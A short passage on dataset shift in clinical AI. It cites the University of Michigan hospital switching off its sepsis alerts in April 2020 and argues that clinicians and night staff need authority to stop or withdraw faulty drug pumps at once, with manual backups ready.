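*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the software was producing spurious alerts. A committee could make that decision over several days. But the anesthesiologist in the room must be able to stop a drug pump at once, and someone on duty at night needs the authority to withdraw every pump of the same model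 if a fault may affect other patients. Manual pumps and people who can use them must be ready before any pump is withdrawn.
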